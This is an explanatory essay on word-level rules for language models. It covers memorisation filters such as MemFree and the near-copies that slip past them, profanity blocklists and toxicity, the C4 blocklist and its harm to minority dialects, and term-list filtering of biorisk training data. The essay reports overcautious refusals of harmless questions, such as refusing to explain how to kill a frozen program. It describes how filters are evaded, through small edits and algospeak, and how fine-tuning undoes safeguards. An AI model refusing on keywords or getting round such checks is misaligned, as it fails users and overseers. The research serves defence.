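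Each time the model proposes a token, MemFree checks whether that token and the nine before it appear as a sequence in a record of the training data. If they do, MemFree masks the token and the model uses another. The record is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a sequence it contains but wrongly reports some others, here about 1%. The researchers stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. This reduced the record for 800 gigabytes of training data to 1.6 gigabytes.

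One test of the filter used 30,000 passages from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, the largest model reproduced the next 50 exactly in over 12,000 cases without the filter and in four cases with it. Those four passages were too rare to be in the filter's record.

However, the filtered texts kept much of the original wording. Their BLEU similarity to the originals stayed at around 0.6 for all model sizes, on a scale that here runs from 0 to 1. The researchers classed texts above 0.75 as approximate copies and also saw clear copying in some texts below that. Most outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass the filter, and these could be as small as a misspelling, a different punctuation mark or "&" instead of "and". The researchers also found near-copies in suggestions from the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, which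 had a filter against long matches with public code.

MemFree also blocks harmless text. The researchers checked the reference answers from standard language tests against the record. Among summaries of American bills, 88.6% contained at least one sequence that the filter would block, such as part of the name of a law, compared with 18.5% of short news summaries. Many of these matches are probably Bloom filter errors. At an error rate of 1%, a text with 200 ten-token sequences has an 87% chance of at least one false match.

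Each match changes only one token, so the damage to an English text is usually small. It was much greater in Russian, where the filter would have blocked 42.9% of all sequences in one test. GPT-Neo's mainly English vocabulary splits Russian into so many tokens that ten of them may cover only one or two common words.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how much of a model's copying consists of near-copies. They gave models 50 tokens from a text in the training data and considered 50-token continuations. A continuation counted as a near-copy if inserting, deleting or substituting at most five tokens would turn it into the original. They then added up the probabilities of the original and its near-copies, as the earlier calculation did for the three expressions of one meaning.

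The researchers couldn't add up every near-copy, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than $10^{12}$ ways to change up to two tokens out of 50. Instead, they used a beam search that kept 20 partial texts at a time, so their totals are minimums.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model gave the exact continuation a probability of 0.143. Including near-copies, the total probability was at least 0.716. If a filter blocked only the exact continuation and rescaled the remaining probabilities, the formula for $M'$ gives a probability of at least 0.67 that the model would still produce a near-copy.

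The researchers counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.001 probability of producing it. For the largest OLMo 2 model and a sample of Wikipedia text, 1.42% of passages met this condition when only exact copies counted, and 2.57% when near-copies counted too. For the largest Llama 2 model and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages met it only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of these, the model could not produce the exact text with the sampling settings used, so a test for exact copies would have found none of them.

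Some near-copies differ from the original only in the spacing around a dash. A filter could catch these by normalising the text before comparing strings. Others have different spellings or small changes in syntax, and catching them would need a more tolerant comparison. The experiment gives the model 50 tokens of the original each time, so it doesn't show how often a model would copy the book in response to an ordinary request.

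### Matching more than the exact string

The simplest change to try is matching word stems, but this gave no overall improvement when Jon and colleagues trained their translation model with stems on the list instead of full words. The share of banned words that came back in another form fell from 25% to 17%, which they describe as partial success, but the share that came back in exactly the forbidden form rose from 9% to 22%. Counted by dictionary form, the share of banned words that appeared rose from 34% to 39%, and the BLEU score fell slightly.

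A separate program that compares stems would be more reliable than a model that has to learn how a word's forms are related, but it can still block unrelated words. The Porter stemmer, a widely used program for English, reduces both *organ* and *organization* to *organ*, so a rule against one would also block the other. Comparing stems also doesn't catch synonyms or descriptions.

A filter can instead allow a certain number of differences, as Cooper and colleagues did. This suits long passages, because two people are very unlikely to write the same 50 tokens independently with only five differences. It works badly for short words, because a filter that allows one changed, added or missing letter in *pot* would also match *pet*, *pit*, *port*, *post* and *spot*. Even for passages, Ippolito and colleagues caution that their similarity threshold might produce many false alarms, since people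 might not regard every text above it as a copy.

To catch synonyms and descriptions, a system needs a classifier that judges meaning. Such a classifier could recognise "what you wear to bed" as a reference to pyjamas even if nobody had put the phrase on a list. Its accuracy then matters a great deal, as the earlier example shows. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the answers that express the unwanted meaning and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. The table compares it with a ban on the first expression alone:

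| Rule | Meaning reaches the user if the system withholds blocked answers | Meaning reaches the user if the model tries again until an answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the first expression | 35% | 87.5% |
| Classifier | 9.5% | 66% |

With repeated tries, the classifier still lets the meaning through in two out of three cases. The model has few other things to say in this example, so most new tries express the same meaning and the classifier eventually misses one. To reduce the figure to 5%, the classifier would have to catch about 99.7% of the answers that express this meaning. A developer who wants to suppress a meaning that the model is very likely to express should therefore limit the number of tries or change what the model tends to say.

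When the meaning is rare, false alarms are the greater problem, as with the slur filter. If ten answers in a million express the meaning, this classifier catches nine of them and blocks about 20,000 harmless answers.

People can also disguise their wording to evade a classifier. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this using seven language models and 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation in English, which covered seven categories of algospeak and five levels of disguise. Heavier disguise made the examples harder to detect but also made the disguised terms harder to understand.

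This trade-off limits what people gain by disguising a message. Readers must still understand the message after the classifier stops recognising it, so someone who wants to reach a large audience can't rely on a private code. The study doesn't show how wide the range of workable disguises is in practice, because it used language models in place of human readers. A community that has used a code for years may understand spellings that a model would misinterpret. To make detection more systematic, *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of indirect expressions for language models that detect coded language.

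Classifiers may be better than word lists at detecting implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility without using a slur. But they also need to account for the context in which people use a word, and the TikTok creators complained that the platform's moderation ignored it. If a classifier flags harmless posts about being a lesbian, the people who write them have the same reason to use algospeak as they would with a blocklist.

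### When stopping accidental use is enough

A developer can also use a word-level rule only to prevent accidental use of a word, accepting that the rule won't remove the meaning. In the earlier calculation, the ban reduced the first expression from 60% to zero. That is all a company needs if it has renamed a product and doesn't want its chatbot to use the old name, because describing the product in other words does no harm.

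Banning words works when the wording itself is the problem and nobody has a strong reason to get around the ban. It didn't work for the Instagram tags, because the community wanted to keep finding its posts. Copied text falls between these two cases. MemFree prevents almost all exact copying, but a publisher would be unlikely to accept a page of a novel with a few commas changed, and a phone number is just as private with spaces between the digits. Ippolito and colleagues therefore regard filters against exact copying as necessary but not sufficient.

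Even a rule with this limited aim can have side effects, because banning a word shifts its probability to other words. The replacement may be a better word, a clumsy one or another cliché. A developer can check by generating a few hundred texts with the ban in force and seeing which expressions have become more common, as Paech and colleagues' software does after its first round of bans. Unlike a community of users, a model with fixed weights won't invent a new spelling when the list is updated, but the update will again shift probability to other words.

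## Whether word rules serve their purposes: offensive language, dangerous knowledge and style

A rule can remove a word without achieving the rule's purpose, and how often this happens depends on the purpose. Filters against swearwords did little to reduce hostile text. A list of technical terms did much more to limit a model's dangerous knowledge, but researchers used the list to choose training documents, not to block words in the model's output. In scientific abstracts, "delve" became rarer once it was notorious, while other typical chatbot words kept spreading.

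### Swearword filters and hostile text

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared a word filter with other ways to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, less offensive. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and gave the model the first half as a prompt. The model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective, Jigsaw's program for scoring online comments, then rated each continuation from 0 to 1. A high score means readers would probably find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave a discussion. The researchers called a text toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

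The word filter masked any token that would complete a word from a public list of profanity and slurs. One alternative trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents with very low toxicity scores. Another, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity while it writes. The table shows the chance of at least one toxic text among the continuations.

| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
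|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Word filter | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 5% | 17% | 49% |

The word filter lowered the figures by only five to seven percentage points. Further training did far better, but the model still produced toxic continuations for more than half of the toxic prompts. PPLM's results look better than they should because the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave the model fewer chances to write something toxic. PPLM also took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2.

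The filter may reduce hostility even less than the table indicates. Programs like Perspective rely heavily on swearwords and slurs as cues, so removing those words can lower a text's score without making it any friendlier. In one sample, the researchers had raised the logits of tokens typical of non-toxic text, and the model continued the prompt "These idiots will not stop until they make you rage, it is" with "time for both of them to be stabbed!", a threat made entirely of ordinary words.

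This doesn't seem to have changed much with newer models. Ahmed and colleagues found that masking slurs and profanities in Llama 3 8B also reduced toxicity only slightly.

### Hate without slurs, and slurs without hate

Hateful writing often contains no word that anyone would put on a blocklist. Gehman and colleagues found an example among the web pages used to train GPT-2. Someone had posted the page to r/WhiteRights, a forum that Reddit later banned. In the passage they reproduce, the writer complains about the "lying, anti White media" and about "Islamic terrorists slaughtering our people". The passage contains no slurs or swearwords, and most of its vocabulary could come from a news report. Readers recognise the hostility because they understand whom the writer is blaming and who "our people" are.

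OpenAI tried to keep offensive material out of GPT-2's training data by blocking a list of offensive forums. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents were still toxic, about twice the share in an independent reconstruction of the same collection.

A slur can also appear in text that isn't hateful:

- A historian or a court reporter may quote it.
- Members of the group it targets may have reclaimed it and use it among themselves, often as a friendly form of address.
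- In counter-speech, someone repeats the word in order to object to it.

A blocklist stops an offensive word even when it isn't used as an insult. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two versions of a tweet in which the writer confronts a man for disrespecting a woman. One version calls him "this guy". The other, in African American English, uses a form of the n-word as a word for a man. The writer makes the same complaint in both, but a filter with that word on its list would stop only the second.

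It may still be reasonable for a company to ban its own chatbot from ever using a slur, since the chatbot belongs to no group that could reclaim the word and can usually discuss it without printing it. The same ban does more damage when it applies to what users write or to a model's training text.

### The blocklist behind C4

C4 is a large collection of English web text that many developers have used to train language models. Its creators excluded every page that contained even one word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces the list to a search engine, which used it to keep "bad" words out of automatic suggestions. A company loses little by leaving "sex" out of its search suggestions, but removing every page with that word also removes pages about sex education, contraception and sex discrimination.

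Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) warn in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that this filter also excluded harmless uses of the listed words, which may leave gaps in what models trained on C4 can write about. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on C4 and tested it with Gehman and colleagues' prompts and scoring. They also trained a version on only the 22% of C4 documents that Perspective scored as least toxic. In a further test, that version generated text up to four times, stopping once a separate classifier accepted the result.

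| Version of the model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on C4 | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Trained on the least toxic 22% of C4 | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| The same, with an output classifier | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Without a prompt, the model trained on C4 produced toxic text about half as often as GPT-2, but with a prompt the two produced it almost equally often. The models differ in size and in most of their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the blocklist. It shows, however, that a model trained on pages that contain no listed words can still continue a hostile sentence in a hostile way.

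A blocklist can be more useful when combined with a method that responds to meaning. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), researchers first applied a blocklist to the training data. They then used a language model to find more harmful documents by measuring how well certain trigger phrases, on subjects such as racism, fitted each document. The paper reports that models trained on the resulting data had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on data filtered only with the blocklist.

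### What stronger methods cost minorities

The classifiers in the C4 experiment reduced toxicity far more than word lists did, and human raters confirmed that the text had become less toxic. But Welbl and colleagues found that the models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong filtering, people often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that the automatic test still gave. The test also cut texts off after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word, so a harmless text could count as toxic if a longer word was cut to *ass*.

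Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the effect on minorities. Their measure was perplexity, which here shows how badly the model predicts a given text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 for harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method, GeDi, the difference between dialects grew as the researchers increased the strength. Perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-Aligned English in the original model, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest setting.

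The researchers also had the models continue 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in each dialect, and asked people to compare the results with plain GPT-2. All the detoxified versions were more likely to change the subject when the tweet was in African American English. For example, one continued the tweet about the disrespected woman with text about heaven and Michigan.

These methods learned what counts as toxic from online comments that people had rated, not from a word list. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear unusually often in them. Raters who don't know African American English also tend to mistake it for rudeness. A classifier trained on these ratings partly learns to treat the names and the dialect as signs of toxicity. It may therefore repeat the main fault of a blocklist, which is to react to a word regardless of what the sentence means. The fault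 would also be harder to notice than in a blocklist, because there is no list to check.

The same fault can make a chatbot refuse harmless questions. A model that has learned to associate "kill" with violence may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which in 2018 could discuss Christianity but not Islam. A developer can test for this with pairs of questions that share an alarming word, one harmless and one harmful. If the model refuses both, it is reacting to the word. China's safety assessment similarly limits wrongful refusals on political subjects.

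### Why a model may need to have seen offensive text

Removing offensive text from the training data also removes examples from which a model can learn to recognise it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write it but also worse at identifying it. Such filtering is therefore a poor choice for a company that wants to use the model to moderate content.

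*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) goes further and argues that some toxic training data can make the final model less toxic. The researchers trained several models on different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it were better at classifying toxicity and represented it internally in a way that was easier to separate from other features. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but were easier to correct when the researchers applied detoxification methods.

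Developers still have reason to clean their data. The advantage appears only if someone later corrects the model, and the researchers say that too much toxic data may again make a model harder to steer. They studied only toxicity and don't know how much toxic data is best. Still, the result weakens the case for the C4 approach of excluding a page for a single bad word. If a model has never read a slur, it may not understand what a user means by one, or why somebody is upset about it.

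### Using a term list to keep dangerous knowledge out

Word rules about dangerous knowledge are meant to keep readers from learning how to do harm. Banning a pathogen's name from the model's output does little to prevent this, because the model can describe the pathogen without naming it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead used a list of terms before training to find documents that a model should never learn from, since a model can't paraphrase a fact it never learned.

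They worked with relatively harmless biology that is close to the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Their list of terms came from 15,231 scientific papers on such subjects. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper, then checked whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risks. The researchers kept 6,178 terms. They treated any document with two or more of these terms as suspicious, which included 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training collection.

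In tests on documents with known labels, the list found 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant, depending on the test set. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", which any medical student might use. If it were used to filter users' questions, the list would block many harmless ones.

The researchers therefore added a second stage, a classifier that assessed the content of only the flagged documents. They set a low threshold for rejecting a document. In a variant that rejected only documents it rated at least 50% likely to be relevant, the classifier removed 0.94% of the main collection. By that stricter standard, about eight out of nine documents the list had flagged were harmless.

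They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about this kind of biology. The questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. For a harder test, they hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

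| Documents removed from training | Multiple choice | Hidden options | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| All that the term list flagged | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Only those the classifier also rejected | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. They scored about ten points above chance on the multiple-choice version, possibly because they could still rule out implausible answers. The word list alone worked about as well as the two stages together and lowered scores on the general tests by about half a point. The classifier helped mainly by returning harmless documents to the training data.

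This is a much better result than word lists achieved against hostile text, probably because scientists want colleagues to find and understand their papers. They therefore use standard terms, and hardly any relevant document avoids all 6,178 of them, whereas someone writing an insult can choose from the whole language. Removing entire documents also helped, because it removed passages that explain a method in plain words along with the technical terms around them.

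### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so a safeguard has to survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Attackers can typically undo those safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled Circuit Breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material, but it left the filtered models' knowledge of the removed material unchanged.

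Fine-tuning a model to avoid a subject leaves most of its knowledge of the subject in place, much as Luo and colleagues found for suppressed words, and a little more training can make that knowledge usable again. If the subject was instead filtered out of the training data, the model has to learn it for the first time.

A filtered model can still use the facts if someone supplies them. When the researchers put a paper's abstract into the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A chatbot that can search the web might therefore find and use information that was filtered out of its training data. Circuit Breaking prevented models from using supplied text in this way, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers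 point out that a person with the same search tool could read the paper themselves, so the model adds little in that case.

They also concede that 10,000 steps isn't much, since someone who can run 100 steps can usually run more. They expect suitable training text to be harder to get. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000. The experiment covers only fairly small models not trained as chatbots, and answering test questions is very different from the practical skills an attacker would need.

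O'Brien and colleagues also looked at why filtering works for biology but not reliably for offensive language. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic or harmful text, and these were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They speculate that filtering can remove a scientific fact because it is precise and appears in only a few documents. Rudeness, in their explanation, is a tendency that needs no special knowledge, so a model can put an insult together from words and attitudes found throughout its training data.

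### Training against the removed documents

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trains models on filtered text, but after every 50 steps it adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed documents. It uses medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measures how many tokens of medical papers a model needs in fine-tuning before it can predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

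| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1,030 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing single medical tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then suppressing the subject after training | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, DETER made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, with hardly any loss in general text prediction. The loss was somewhat greater for biology, the field closest to medicine. The token method is closest to a word-level rule, because it replaces medical words inside documents that otherwise stay in the training data. It worked better than removing whole documents, but much less well than DETER.

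The absolute numbers are small. Every method failed in the end, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining data. Filtering failed here after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million, but the figures can't be compared directly because the models differ in size and subject and the experiments measure different things. A model can learn to predict medical papers better by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts.

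Mistakes in choosing the documents matter more with DETER than with filtering. If a classifier wrongly labels a harmless biology page as medical, filtering only deprives the model of that page, while DETER may also train the model against its contents. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, and they caution that their results may not hold for larger models or for knowledge that is actually dangerous.

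### The rise and fall of "delve"

"Delve" became the best-known sign of machine-written English after ChatGPT appeared. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) compared words like it with older terms of similar meaning in Scopus, a large database of scientific publications. The share of papers with "delve" in the title, abstract or keywords rose from 0.07% in 2022 to 1.05% in 2024, an increase of 1,360%. "Investigate" rose by only 8.9% over the same period. "Intricate" rose by 727% and "complex" by 18%. Because the older terms rose so much less, a change in what scientists studied is unlikely to explain the increases.

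*Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) counted words month by month in the abstracts of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. "Delve" peaked in early 2024. Studies that appeared in March and April that year linked several words to language models, and those words became rarer from April. The paper suggests that many authors noticed and changed their abstracts. "Significant", a much less conspicuous word that language models also favour, kept becoming more common.

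*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) has figures up to 2025 for journals from the publisher MDPI. The table shows the share of abstracts that contain each word.

| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| pivotal | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| crucial | 3.3% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
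| robust | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| enhance | 3.1% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |

From 2024 to 2025, the share of abstracts containing "delve", already tiny, fell by two-thirds, while the share containing "enhance" rose by 2.7 percentage points. In 265,000 abstracts, roughly the number for 2025, this means about 500 fewer with "delve" and 7,000 more with "enhance". Someone who tracked only "delve" would have thought the influence of language models was shrinking.

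The habit extends beyond abstracts, which authors are most likely to have a chatbot polish. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 20 words that language models favour through the full text of arXiv papers. Between 2015 and 2025, their share of all words more than doubled, from 0.240% to 0.548% in abstracts and from 0.110% to 0.254% in the rest of the text.

Newer models also favor different words. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek's tend to use "via" and "beyond" when they write titles for papers, and both words have become noticeably more common in real titles since 2025. Many models also use "the" and "of" less than human authors do, and both words have declined in abstracts. A blocklist can't correct this underuse, because it only stops a model from using words.

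We can't tell from these counts whether "delve" declined because authors deleted it or because newer models used it less. Some of the growth in other words may come from people who picked them up by reading. Whatever the cause, the effect was like that of a word-level rule with a very short list. The notorious words became rarer, and less noticeable ones replaced them as the marks of machine writing.

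### Better prose or better disguise

Whether banning clichés improves writing depends on why they are a problem. If readers are tired of seeing the same words everywhere, a ban helps directly, and the Antislop experiments suggest it needn't make the prose worse.

Often, though, a cliché is a symptom of missing content. Replacing the clichés in the invented sentence "This study delves into the intricate interplay between sleep and memory" might give "This study examines the complex relationship between sleep and memory". The new version is plainer but equally empty, because neither sentence includes what the study found. A word-level rule can't fix this the way an editor could, by asking the author for the result.

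The ban also removes a warning. A reviewer who sees "delve" and "intricate" in one paragraph may check the references more carefully in case a chatbot invented them. If the author has a program replace the words, the references are no more reliable, but the reviewer has less reason to check them. The rule works well for an author who wants to hide the use of a chatbot, at least until readers learn the next set of signs.

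Such words were never good evidence that a machine wrote a particular text. Even at its most popular, "delve" appeared in only about one paper in a hundred, and some authors have always used it. A ban therefore does some good by protecting those authors from suspicion. Researchers could separate the ban's effect on clarity from its effect on suspicion by giving readers the same texts with and without clichés, and asking how clear each text is and whether they think a machine wrote it. If only the answers to the second question changed, the ban would be hiding machine authorship without making the writing clearer.

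### When a word list is enough

Filtering text with a word list takes very little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues cleared 91.6% of their pretraining documents with a string search on ordinary processors, so their classifier had to process only the rest. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

People can also inspect a list. Because C4's blocklist was public, critics could point out that it contained "sex". Xu and colleagues had to run experiments to find out that detoxified models handle "gay" and "Muslim" badly. A public list can still be unfair, but anyone can find a bad entry, and the operator can delete it the same day. To correct a classifier, the operator may have to collect new examples, retrain it and check that the correction hasn't caused new mistakes.

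Word lists are also predictable. The same text always gets the same result, so a company can tell its customers exactly what the filter does and repeat the check later. A classifier's decision can change because of an unrelated word in the sentence or an update to the classifier.

These advantages are enough when the word itself is harmful. A slur in a customer-service chat or an obscenity in a children's reading app is unacceptable in almost any context, and such words rarely have a legitimate use there. It matters little if the filter sometimes makes the model rephrase a harmless sentence. The same is true for a publisher who is tired of reading "delve". Brian Hood's name in ChatGPT was a different case, because the harm came from a false claim about him rather than from the name.

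When context does matter, a list can still serve as a first filter, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues. An operator could use it to find every answer that contains a slur, then have a classifier decide whether the answer quotes the word or insults someone with it. This would let the model answer a historian's question. But it would miss hateful text that contains no listed word, like the page from r/WhiteRights, because that text would never reach the classifier.
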